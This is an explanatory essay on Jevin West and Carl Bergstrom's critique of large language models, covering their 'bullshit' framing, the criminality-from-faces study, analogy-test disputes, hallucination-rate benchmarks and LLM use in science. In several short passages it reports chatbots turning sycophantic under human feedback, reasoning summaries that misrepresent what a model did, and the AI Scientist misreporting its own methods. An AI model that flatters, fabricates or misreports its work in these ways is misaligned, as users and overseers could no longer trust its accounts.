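# Jevin West on generative AI, misinformation and calling bullshit

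## Jevin West and the method of "Calling Bullshit"

Jevin West is an information scientist at the University of Washington in Seattle who studies how good and bad ideas spread through science and the wider public. With Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the same university, he created the course "Calling Bullshit" and wrote the 2020 book of that name. Both teach people without technical training to question claims that rest on numbers and algorithms. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, West has applied the same scepticism to large language models (LLMs), systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. He argues that LLMs produce bullshit in a precise sense of the word, endanger science and make political misinformation cheap to produce. He did much of this work with Bergstrom and some of it alone.

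### From the study of science to the study of misinformation

West began by studying science itself. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Umeå University in Sweden in 2011 and 2012, according to the university's *Jevin West* (2025). He also co-founded Eigenfactor.org, a free website that maps the scientific literature and identifies influential papers and journals, according to the Murrow Symposium's *Jevin West*. Researchers in this field, which they call the "science of science", use papers, citations and journals as data to study, among other things, how a dubious finding gains a following among scientists. West's worry about what LLMs will do to journals grew out of this earlier work. He is now a professor in the University of Washington's Information School, whose *iSchool Committees* lists him as Associate Dean for Research for 2026–27.

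West moved towards public misinformation in the second half of the 2010s. On 22 July 2019 the university announced the Center for an Informed Public, with West as its first director. Holtz (2019), in *Center for an Informed Public to study and combat misinformation*, reported that the Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation gave $600,000. West founded the center with Emma Spiro and Chris Coward of the Information School, the legal scholar Ryan Calo, and Kate Starbird, who studies rumours on social media during crises. The center studies how false information spreads. It also teaches, advises on policy and works with public libraries.

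The founders were concerned that people would suspect them of wanting to silence conservative views in particular, Parry (2019) reported in *Healthier democracy inspires new research center to confront misinformation*. They responded that misinformation comes from all sides. West told Holtz, "This is not a left or right issue."

According to Grass (2021) in *Fighting the tide*, West's two-year term ended in September 2021, when Starbird took over. West stayed on the center's executive council and kept helping to lead its teaching, which includes MisinfoDay, an event for high-school students. He told Grass that spending days and nights chasing misinformation "sometimes seems futile". The center has published rapid research on election rumours since 2020, and the University of Washington's *The latest news from the UW* shows it doing so again before the November 2026 midterm elections.

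### What counts as bullshit

Bergstrom and West (2020) remark in *Calling Bullshit* that people often use the word "bullshit" the way small children use "unfair", for anything they dislike. *The Nature of Bullshit*, a lesson from their free 2025 online course, defines it more narrowly as language or other communication "intended to appear authoritative or persuasive" with no regard for whether it is true or logically consistent.

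The idea that bullshit involves indifference to truth comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On Bullshit* starts from the milder word "humbug" and goes on to distinguish the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Fast Company's *Why experts are using the word bullshit to describe AI's flaws* gives the example of a used-car salesman who would use the same talking points whether or not each one was true. A bullshitter can therefore say true things, so catching someone in an error is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove bullshit. Frankfurt thought bullshit was worse than lying because the liar at least acknowledges the authority of truth.

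Bergstrom and West's definition adds an air of authority, so it covers a misleading chart or a statistical model as well as a sales pitch. It also keeps the word "intended", which applies to a salesman, but philosophers disagree about whether an LLM has anything like intentions.

Bergstrom and West pair the definition with Brandolini's law, the programmer Alberto Brandolini's observation that refuting bullshit takes about ten times the effort of producing it. The tenfold figure is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but the imbalance is easy to recognise. Anyone can make up a statistic in a few seconds, while checking it may take an afternoon. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) makes bullshit easier to produce, and Bergstrom and West ask their students whether it can also make bullshit easier to refute.

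### How a language model comes to be fluent and wrong

In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, Bergstrom and West explain LLMs with an unfinished sentence about a horse and a cow that have eaten their fill of grass and return home to the... Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. Developers build this ability in a first stage called pre-training. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes this stage in similar terms. The model turns words into numbers and calculates which word is likely to come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next word in the text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. It repeats this step an enormous number of times.

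Next-word prediction never checks whether a sentence is true. When a fact appears many times in the training text, the most likely word is usually the true one. But when the training text contains little on a subject, the most likely continuation can be a plausible name, date or quotation that has no source. When Bergstrom and West asked ChatGPT for leftist critiques of Western civilisation, it produced a line about neoliberalism that sounded like Noam Chomsky and attributed it to him, but he never said it.

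After pre-training, a model goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers teach it which answers to give. Ratings can favour accuracy, but only as far as the raters can recognise it. The comparison with a phone's autocomplete, which the two authors like, therefore suits pre-training better than the later stages.

### Testing a claim without opening the black box

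The main idea of *Calling Bullshit* is that readers seldom need to inspect a neural network to question a claim based on it. Bergstrom and West explain why in *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study on the Calling Bullshit course website. Someone making a quantitative argument assembles data, feeds the data into an analytic procedure, and draws conclusions from the results. The procedure is the "black box", which may be a simple statistical test or a deep neural network. Outsiders usually cannot judge it, but they can ask where the data came from, whether the data represent the thing in question, and whether the conclusion follows from the results.

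Their best-known AI example is a November 2016 paper in which two engineers, Wu and Zhang, reported that software could tell criminals from non-criminals by the face alone. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) combines that paper with a later reply to its critics. Wu and Zhang used 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men between 18 and 55, none with facial hair or scars. A web crawler gathered the 1,126 photographs of non-criminals from the internet. Of the 730 photographs of criminals, police authorities had published 330 as pictures of wanted suspects, and one city's police department supplied the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement.

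Wu and Zhang cropped every photograph to the face, converted it to greyscale, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels and trained four types of classifier, testing each on pictures not used in its training. The best one, a convolutional neural network, sorted 89.51% of the photographs correctly. For comparison, a program that labelled every man a non-criminal would have scored about 61%. They also found three features that separated the two groups. On average, the criminals had a more curved upper lip, a smaller angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and slightly less distance between the inner corners of the eyes.

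Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, another of the joint case studies, criticizes the photographs used. Companies and professionals put portraits on websites to make a good impression, and the sitter has often chosen the picture, whereas police ID photographs aren't chosen to flatter. The two sets therefore differ in purpose as well as in the criminal record of the people they show. The label "criminal" is also a problem. Wu and Zhang say the criminals were people convicted in court, and Bergstrom and West point to research finding that juries convict unattractive defendants more often. If judges in China share that bias, the software may have learned which faces get convicted rather than which faces belong to criminals.

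Smiling spreads the corners of the mouth and straightens the upper lip, so the nose-to-mouth angle grows and the lip's curvature falls. Those are two of the three features that supposedly marked the non-criminals. In the six sample photographs that Wu and Zhang printed, Bergstrom and West saw three men frowning or scowling and three smiling faintly. They saw the same contrast in the composite faces generated from each group. They concluded that the software was detecting which collection a photograph came from, largely by whether the person was smiling or frowning.

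Wu and Zhang disagreed, saying that they had controlled for expressions such as smiling, though not for "faint micro-expressions", and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composites, only somewhat more relaxed faces. They also reported that accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance, when they assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random. When they added visual noise to mask any trace of particular cameras, the neural network still reached about 77% accuracy.

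These checks address different objections from the one Bergstrom and West had raised. The test with random labels shows that the classifiers were not just memorising a small set of pictures. But shuffling the labels also breaks the link between a man's label and the source of his photograph, so the test cannot show whether the classifiers were detecting criminal faces or police photographs. The noise hides a camera's signature but does not remove a smile. Wu and Zhang conceded other points. They called it "a serious oversight" to have taken court convictions at face value, and they guessed that accuracy would drop if they could control for the men's social and economic status.

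Their reply also contains a calculation that is black-box reasoning of a good kind. Suppose the software flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else, and that 0.36% of the population are criminals. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is then

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044,

or about 4.4%. Even if the headline accuracy were sound, more than nineteen of every twenty men it flagged would be innocent. Wu and Zhang offered the sum to calm their critics and said they opposed any practical use of the method.

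Independent computer-vision researchers later reached much the same verdict on the data. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) observed that any difference between the web portraits and the police-supplied ones matches the labels exactly, and that a neural network will learn to use it. They also examined a later paper by Hashemi and Hall that reported 97% accuracy. Every "criminal" picture in that study was a scan of a printed mugshot, made with one model of camera, and every "non-criminal" picture was a photograph of a live person. One of its authors told Bowyer and colleagues of an agreement with the journal to retract it. To show how easily this happens, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 frontal faces from each of two standard collections, one of mugshots and one of ordinary photographs, and a simple classifier separated the collections accurately.

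The broad objection, that the software may have learned to recognize the source of the photographs, is therefore well supported. Smiling is probably part of the explanation, but nobody outside the project has measured expressions across all 1,856 pictures, and smiling does not obviously account for the third feature, the distance between the eyes.

Bergstrom and West admit that some faults lie inside the algorithm, where only a specialist will find them. They believe the training data are more often to blame, though they give no figures. The method is harder to apply to commercial LLMs because the companies seldom fully disclose what text they used, but a reader can still examine the output.

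### A game and a second course

In 2019 Bergstrom and West released Which Face Is Real, an online game in which players see two portraits, one a photograph of a real person and the other generated by the program StyleGAN, and pick the real one. West opened the center's launch on 3 December 2019 with a similar puzzle, before an audience of more than 400. Parry (2019), in *Center for an Informed Public launches; UW, WSU to team up*, reported that only about half chose correctly, roughly what guessing would yield. One pair of pictures proves little about people's abilities in general, but it showed the audience how hard the task can be. Bergstrom and West say that people have played the game tens of millions of times, and that its faces are now dated because image generators have improved a great deal.

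The earlier course had meanwhile spread well beyond Seattle. More than 70 universities were using it in 2019, according to the University of Washington Information School's page *Center for an Informed Public*. On the website of *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines*, West and Bergstrom report that the number has since passed 130, that they teach 180 students themselves each autumn, and that the book has sold over 100,000 copies in English and been translated into eleven other languages. These figures measure demand, not whether students become better at spotting bullshit.

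That website hosts the pair's second course, *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, released in February 2025. Bergstrom and West (2025) promise lessons of five to ten minutes each on what LLMs are, how they work and how to live with them. They grant that letting people talk to computers in ordinary language is a dramatic step forward, but predict that LLMs will also fill the world with bullshit on a scale never seen before.

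The course's 18 lessons run from next-word prediction through search, writing, education and science to democracy. In *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, a guide for instructors, Bergstrom and West place the course in the humanities rather than computer science because its subject is what it means to be human where LLMs are everywhere. They want students to judge when an LLM is worth using and why, rather than train to operate the tools, and they put perhaps the most weight on reasons not to use one. In a talk he gave without West, announced in SODAS's *Modern day oracles or bullshit machines*, Bergstrom described the intended audience as every college freshman and high-school student.

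Students already use chatbots daily and often feel uneasy about it, so instructors following the guide bring out both the benefits and the harms and let the class work out a position through argument. In one exercise, students write possible uses of an LLM on sticky notes and sort them into three boxes. Bergstrom and West would put an appeal against a parking ticket in the "go ahead" box and a child's fan letter to an athlete under "never". An email asking a professor about an internship goes in between, because an LLM can show a student who has never written one what it looks like, but the student has to supply their own reasons for wanting the internship.

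## Whether language models bullshit, hallucinate or reason

Engineers call a false statement that an LLM makes up a "hallucination". In Lesson 2 of their course *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines*, Bergstrom and West argue that this word misleads people and that "bullshit" is better. Whether they are right depends partly on what bullshit requires of a speaker and partly on what LLMs can do, which has changed a great deal since the course came out in February 2025.

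### The case against "hallucination"

According to Bergstrom and West, an LLM has no ground truth (established facts to check a sentence against), no model of physics, no rules of logic and no bodily experience of the things its words refer to. It puts words in statistically likely orders. Because it does not know the truth, they argue, it cannot lie, but its developers designed it to produce plausible answers in an authoritative tone, which fits Bergstrom and West's definition of bullshit.

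An LLM that invents a reference is therefore doing what its designers built it to do, which is to "guess, and sound confident while doing it". The word "hallucination" is misleading because doctors treat hallucination as a sign that something has stopped working properly, and because a person who hallucinates has false perceptions, whereas an LLM has no perceptions at all.

Bergstrom had already made a similar case without West, in a 2023 essay for the magazine Undark with the biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu. West was more informal in September 2025, when he told the podcast Intelligent Machines that ChatGPT was "one of the biggest BSers of all", according to TWiT's software-generated *Intelligent Machines 836 transcript* (2025), which may not be exact. He added that people expect computers to be predictable, like a calculator adding four and eight. Developers have instead optimised LLMs to resemble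 humans, so users struggle to reconcile how the machine behaves with what they expect of a computer.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reached much the same conclusion in a 2024 paper, *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They summarised it for general readers in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, where they contrast ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. Macbeth's eyesight normally connects him to the world, but this time it has failed. ChatGPT's text never had that connection, so nothing has failed when the text is false. Lesson 2 applies the word "bullshit" to an LLM's errors, but Hicks and his co-authors hold that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true.

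They also argue that the choice of word matters, because "hallucination" makes a program sound like a person with a mind and can shift blame from the companies and users responsible for it. They offered no experiment to show that people who hear "bullshit" use chatbots more carefully. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison agreed that people should resist treating chatbots as human, but he considered it more urgent to warn new users that the answers may be false. The statement "ChatGPT will lie to you" is wrong by Frankfurt's standards, but a beginner understands it at once.

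### Whether a machine can be indifferent

Frankfurt's bullshitter also tries to hide his indifference to the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater knew that a program may have no intentions, so they distinguished two kinds of bullshit. "Hard" bullshit involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and "soft" bullshit does not. They say LLMs produce at least the soft kind.

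Sarah Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University, thinks this leaves a gap (*Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, 2024). She points out that wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and pebbles may happen to spell "hi", but nobody accuses the wind or the pebbles of bullshitting, because they have not said anything. If an LLM has no mind, perhaps it has not said anything either. She therefore drops mental states from the definition. On her account, a system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true.

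LLMs bullshit in this sense by default when they simply generate the next word, but they don't have to. In October 2023, for example, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond, though she knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it answered the same question by saying that there was no record of the incident. Fisher concedes that other users could still get invented versions, so the change may not have lasted. She argues that developers can add a check. Software can compare a draft answer with published sources before the user sees it, retrieve a passage instead of composing one, or pass a calculation to a program such as Wolfram|Alpha.

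The test is easy to pass. Fisher says a system only has to take some account of truth or falsity, so its answer need not be true and its sources need not be good. A chatbot that copied a false claim from a bad website would be mistaken but not bullshitting. A chatbot that can search the web might bullshit in one answer and not in the next, depending on whether it ran the search.

In *Output first*, a set of lecture slides, the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt proposes to look at the answers themselves. He builds on an objection to Hicks and his co-authors by Gunkel and Coghlan, who noted in 2025 that developers fine-tune some models for correctness and that those models appear to track the truth. Calling them wholly indifferent to it is therefore misleading. Wyatt counts an assertion as bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it does nothing to further the inquiry's aims.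 By this definition, ChatGPT's answer is bullshit if he asks for five recent articles on a theory of truth and none of them exists. If Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reads his draft paper and finds real flaws in the argument, its report is not bullshit, whatever happened inside the model.

This matches how most people would describe the two cases, but it loses something that Frankfurt's account captured. If a model guesses a date and happens to be right, Hicks and his co-authors would call that bullshit, and so would Fisher, provided nothing checked the date. Wyatt would not, because the answer helped. If the model instead looks the date up in a reliable encyclopedia that contains a misprint, Fisher would call the result an honest sort of error, while Wyatt may have to call it bullshit, since a wrong date does not help anyone who wanted the right one. Bergstrom and West's definition agrees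 with Frankfurt's on the lucky guess, but it also requires an intention to seem authoritative, which they can most easily attribute to the companies that design the product.

### What human feedback adds

*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is a debate among four groups of researchers. In it, the linguist Emily Bender, writing with Bergstrom and West, called LLMs "simply models of word form distributions extracted from text". Eric Schulz and his group objected that this leaves out RLHF, which trains a model using people's ratings, and instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of instructions carried out well. They wrote that a model's output is "rather uninspiring" without these stages, but that a model trained with them can combine concepts and criticise its own answers. They appealed mainly to the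 experience of people who have used both kinds of model.

Bergstrom and West have since accepted the premise but drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from it. They record their revisions to the course in a *Changelog* (2025), which they were still updating in September 2026. In April 2026 they added RLHF to Lesson 1 as the "second essential step" of training, without which a text predictor could not hold a conversation so well. They warned that this step teaches a model what people want to hear, and that the model becomes sycophantic because people like praise and agreement. Bergstrom had given the same explanation on the podcast seven months earlier, joking that a chatbot would never call him a moron for repeating a question because users would rate the reply badly.

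Both sides are describing the same mechanism. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) refutes the claim that LLMs only reproduce patterns of words, because the ratings add a judgement from outside the text. But raters can reward flattery as easily as accuracy, so RLHF doesn't establish that the judgement was about truth.

### A dispute over shuffled alphabets

West tested a claim about machine reasoning before the course existed. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu had reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could solve analogy problems "zero-shot", meaning without being shown worked examples. Some of the problems used strings of letters. For example, if a b c d turns into a b c e, then i j k l turns into i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. GPT-3 did better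 overall on such problems than 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Letter puzzles of this kind appear on many web pages, and GPT-3 might have learned from them. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore shuffled the alphabet and lengthened the step from one letter to two. The new order began x y l k w b and later ran t n j r q a. In one problem, x y l k becomes x y l b, because b is two places after k. The solver has to make the same change to t n j r, which gives t n j a because a is two places after r.

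Damian Hodel, West's colleague at the Center for an Informed Public, ran 50 problems of each of six types through GPT-3. He and West also recruited 121 University of Washington undergraduates, who each solved 18 problems: six in the original form, six with the longer step, and six with both changes. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types, including the one just described. It did well only at deleting a repeated letter and sorting a jumbled string, neither of which requires finding a letter that isn't already given. The students' accuracy stayed high throughout. Webb had seen the GPT-3 results before the students took part, and had expected people to find the altered problems much harder too.

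Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3 had probably relied on its training data, although they could not inspect those data. They also doubted that a test designed for people measures the same ability in a machine. On the podcast, West made the same point about studies that credit LLMs with empathy. He said that most empathy tests measure only how much empathy a person has, on the assumption that they have some.

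In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation. To find the letter two places after r in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to work out positions in a list, and LLMs of that period were bad at counting. So they let GPT-4, a later model, write and run code. GPT-4 used the code to look up each letter's position and answered 70 of 120 problems correctly, about 58%, which was not significantly different from the people they tested. Without code, on 600 problems, it did significantly worse than people. Of its 50 errors with code, 23 followed a different rule that also fitted the example, and people had made such errors at a similar rate in another study. GPT-4 did about as well on a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues made up, so it had not simply memorised Hodel and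 West's published problems.

The comparison is flawed, however, because Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its working. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from working in steps rather than from counting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that GPT models could generally name the next letter in a made-up alphabet, so an inability to count should not explain their failures, at least on one-step problems.

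The two teams also got different results from people. Webb and colleagues recruited 196 participants online and found that the two-step problems were significantly harder for them than the one-step problems. Hodel and West's students did about equally well on every version, perhaps because, unlike the online participants, they had seen a practice example with the shuffled alphabet. Hodel and West have the stronger argument about GPT-3. The reply shows what a newer model could do with a tool, which does not support the claim that GPT-3 had a general ability to reason by analogy.

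### Reasoning tests in late 2026

Both of those models are several generations out of date. A more recent test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes ARC Prize results showing that by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

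Hodel and West explained GPT-3's performance as recall of old puzzles, but that does not readily account for scores like these, or for the open mathematical problems that AI systems have solved in 2026. The difference between 70.3% and 100% does resemble the 2024 dispute, because in both cases the same model did much better when researchers changed the equipment around it. A score cannot show whether LLMs reason as people do.

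The first version of Bergstrom and West's Lesson 1 said that LLMs "don't engage in logical reasoning". Readers objected, pointing to models that use a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer. On 13 February 2025, Bergstrom and West changed the statement to say that LLMs don't reason the way people do. They still believed that the original statement held for basic models, but decided that a definition of reasoning designed to exclude the newer models was not worth defending.

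They did not carry the change through the whole course. In August 2026, Lesson 2 still listed "no rules of logic" among the things that LLMs lack. That phrase could just mean that nobody programmed such rules in, which is true and would not stop a model from learning to follow them. Lesson 12, *The AI Scientist*, is harder to reconcile with the revision. In June 2026, Bergstrom and West were still telling students there that LLMs "don't reason, synthesize evidence, or draw upon the previous literature". The claim that LLMs don't reason contradicts the correction they had made sixteen months earlier.

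Other entries in the *Changelog* are straightforward concessions. In April 2025 the authors gave photographs to OpenAI's o3 and asked where they were taken. It placed a twilight street scene in Seattle's South Lake Union district and correctly identified a hotel room in Manchester, New Hampshire, from a picture of a person looking out at a baseball field. They called this "pretty amazing", but also frightening, because an authoritarian government could use it to trace people. In September 2025 they accepted that LLMs can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing in text. They limited this concession to five-minute conversations with non-expert judges, the conditions used by the researchers Jones and Bergen.

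Many chatbots display a running commentary such as "I'm analyzing..." while the user waits. In July 2025, Bergstrom and West called these summaries "classic examples of bullshit", citing Anthropic's admission that such summaries do not accurately represent what the model did. The label fits fairly well, because the commentary looks like a report of the machine's work and may lead users to trust the answer more. The underlying steps may still be useful even if the commentary is inaccurate. The photograph results that had impressed Bergstrom and West three months earlier came from a chain-of-thought model.

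### How often models guess

Lesson 2 presents confident guessing as something LLMs do by design. Measurements from late 2026 show that some models do it far more often than others. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

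| Model | Rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and the November figure from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Each is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest has a rate of 50% and gives 10 wrong answers. One that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on a fifth of the rest has a rate of 20% but gives 12 wrong answers. A model that refused every question would score 0%.

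Even so, a range from 4% to 59% is hard to explain if confident guessing is built into every LLM. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI suggested in 2025, in a passage Wyatt quotes, that models hallucinate because standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, just as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers rewards students for filling in every blank. This supports Bergstrom and West's claim that a fabrication is the system working as trained. It also implies that developers can get a different result by training and grading models differently.

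The rates are weaker evidence about regard for truth. A model that declines questions it would have got wrong, while still answering the ones it knows, must have some information about which are which, and this counts against the view that it is indifferent to truth. But a developer could produce the same behaviour by penalising wrong answers, and the model would then have learned to avoid a penalty. Fisher asks whether something assessed the answer before the user saw it, and a low rate suggests this without proving it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would want evidence that the model cares about being right, which a count of refusals can't provide.

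## What language models do to science

West and Bergstrom were worried about misinformation in science before chatbots could write papers. In *Misinformation in and about science*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2021, they wrote that scientists "compete for eyeballs just as journalists do". In an email interview for UW News' *It's not just social media* (2021), they explained that scientists gain by being first and by being noticed, so scientists, universities, funders and journalists often overstate results. Their example was a headline announcing that muons had upended all of physics.

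The same rewards affect which results get published. A finding that a drug does nothing is boring, so journals are reluctant to publish it and many scientists never submit it. The published literature is therefore a biased sample of what scientists have found, and a false claim can come to be accepted as fact. One remedy is the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's design and agrees to publish the results, whatever they turn out to be. West and Bergstrom did not think science was broken, and pointed out that it had produced ten Covid vaccines in fifteen months.

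In June 2022 West told Renstrom for *How Science Fuels a Culture of Misinformation* that university press offices "also play a role in the hype machine", and that scientists should be accountable for the text of press releases. Bergstrom suggested in the same article that scientists approve each release. West also said a one-paragraph 1980 letter in the New England Journal of Medicine was largely responsible for the opioid crisis. Its two authors had asserted, without supporting evidence, that patients treated with narcotics rarely became addicted. The journal took 37 years to add a warning.

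The number of papers was also growing fast before ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022. Hanson, Barreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The strain on scientific publishing*, found that about 47% more articles appeared in 2022 than in 2016. Some of the growth may be welcome, because more researchers around the world can now publish. But LLMs arrived in a system that already rewarded people for writing more. *Lost in a Sea of Information*, a 2026 paper on the glut of microplastics research, likewise blames a "publish or perish" culture and publishers who profit from quantity, and treats generative AI as something this system lets in.

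### Navigating, doing and communicating science

West and Bergstrom extended the argument to LLMs with Emily Bender in the four-sided PNAS debate that Binz and colleagues published in January 2025. They wrote that enthusiasts expect LLMs to help scientists navigate the literature, do research and communicate it. The three doubted that LLMs would do any of these better than the alternatives.

They cited Galactica as a warning about using language models to navigate the scientific literature. Meta trained the model on scientific text and released it in 2022. It invented papers, sometimes attributing them to real authors, and wrote encyclopedia articles about the history of bears in space. Meta took it offline after three days. They concluded that training a model on scientific papers does not guarantee accurate output. Academic search engines already help researchers find earlier work, and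 older software can summarise a set of papers by extracting sentences from them. They also asked what happens when a summary omits an important point, and when one model's errors become training data for the next.

False papers can cause trouble even if a model reports them accurately. A researcher tested this by uploading two fabricated preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about a made-up illness, "bixonimania". *Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies* cites the experiment as a direct demonstration that LLMs can magnify misleading medical claims.

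Bender, Bergstrom and West granted that LLMs may be adequate for checking grammar, transcribing speech, translating and writing code. For most other research tasks, they expected better results from "bespoke and often lightweight models", each designed for and evaluated on one task. Such models are easier to interpret, so researchers can find out why their output varies and fix it. LLMs are opaque, and small changes to a question can make them fail, for which they cited Hodel and West's experiment with shuffled alphabets. They also complained that excitement over LLMs was drawing money and talented people away from more promising approaches. They objected most firmly to proposals to let LLMs stand in for survey participants or experimental subjects, arguing that researchers who want to study people's opinions have to ask people.

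In discussing how science is communicated, Bender, Bergstrom and West object to citations generated by LLMs. A scientist writing a literature review is supposed to derive each claim from the papers cited. An LLM, they argue, produces the claim first and then predicts which citations tend to accompany similar text. The reference may exist and the claim may be true, but the claim did not come from the reference. "At best," they wrote, "LLMs gesticulate toward the shoulders of giants." This criticism applies to a model writing without looking up sources. A system that retrieves papers before summarising them comes closer to the proper order, although someone still has to check that each paper supports the sentence that cites it.

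They also rejected the idea that LLMs give scientists more time for research by writing for them, because scientists work out much of what they think by writing. And they feared deliberate abuse, which is hard to counter because bullshit takes far more effort to refute than to produce (Brandolini's law). It would take almost no effort to swamp a journal with fake papers, and someone could bury a rival's work under machine-written criticism on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research.

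Even so, they wanted no new bans, because they thought the norms of science already rule out every ill-advised use. Replacing human subjects with an LLM amounts to fabricating data. A reviewer who lets an LLM write the review is not doing the job, and an LLM cannot be a co-author because it cannot take responsibility for the paper. They also argued that using an LLM for a first draft is plagiarism, since nobody can tell where its sentences came from. That stretches the meaning of plagiarism, which usually involves copying from someone in particular.

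### Collaborator or tool

Eric Schulz and his group also saw no need for new rules, but for nearly the opposite reason. They compared an LLM to a knowledgeable research assistant who sometimes makes mistakes. Scientists already have to check an assistant's work and take responsibility for it, so the same habits are enough for an LLM. GPT-4 wrote the first draft of the group's own contribution from meeting notes, which Bender, Bergstrom and West would count as plagiarism.

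Schulz's group cited a study by Liang and colleagues, who asked researchers to judge GPT-4's reviews of their own papers. The comments were rated helpful or better by 57.4% of the researchers, and 82.4% said they had gained more from them than from some human reviewers. Being more useful than some human reviewers is a low bar, and the researchers were rating how useful the comments felt, not whether they were correct. Schulz's group also had a more practical answer to the proposal for bespoke models, arguing that one general tool saves scientists the time it takes to build and learn many specialized ones.

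The group also reported that its members could not reproduce their own earlier results while revising a paper, probably because the company that ran the LLM had changed it. They recommended open models that scientists can run on their own computers, where nobody else can alter them.

Bender, Bergstrom and West replied that a person can take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it, while a tool just produces errors. Marco Marelli's group agreed that LLMs are not collaborators but thought them largely beneficial, for instance to researchers who are not native English speakers. They thought a ban would only push people into using LLMs secretly, so they preferred principles: researchers should disclose which model they used and how, publish the prompts and responses where they can, and remain accountable for everything in the paper. They also warned that checking a text may take as much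 time as the LLM saved in writing it. Bender, Bergstrom and West added that no published study had measured how much effort the checking takes, or how well researchers do it under pressure.

Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman argued that even if AI could do all of science, people should still choose the problems and understand the answers themselves. The choice of problems depends on values, which change over time. Scientists no longer approach homosexuality as a disorder, for example, or study genetics through eugenics. A system that predicted nature accurately without helping anyone understand it might satisfy an engineer, but it would miss the purpose of basic science. Schulz's group was willing to let an AI system choose the problems, within ethical and legal limits, if it had proved good at doing so.

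### David Baker's proteins and the $15 paper

In Lesson 12 of their 2025 course, Bergstrom and West compare a use of AI they admire with one they consider "merely hype". The first is the work of their University of Washington colleague David Baker, a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Baker's group built RoseTTAFold, a system that predicts the structures of complex proteins. It also used a model to generate structures for functions that no natural protein performs, then synthesised those proteins to see whether the model was right. Bergstrom and West call these generated structures hallucinations, a word they reject for LLMs in Lesson 2.

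Their other example is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI announced in 2024. It used LLMs to come up with an idea, run the experiments, write the paper and review it for about $15. Bergstrom and West object that it misreported the methods of its own experiments, a mistake that a reader without expertise in the field could easily miss. The biggest difference between the two systems is that Baker's group checked its system's output by making the protein, while Sakana's system used LLMs to review the paper.

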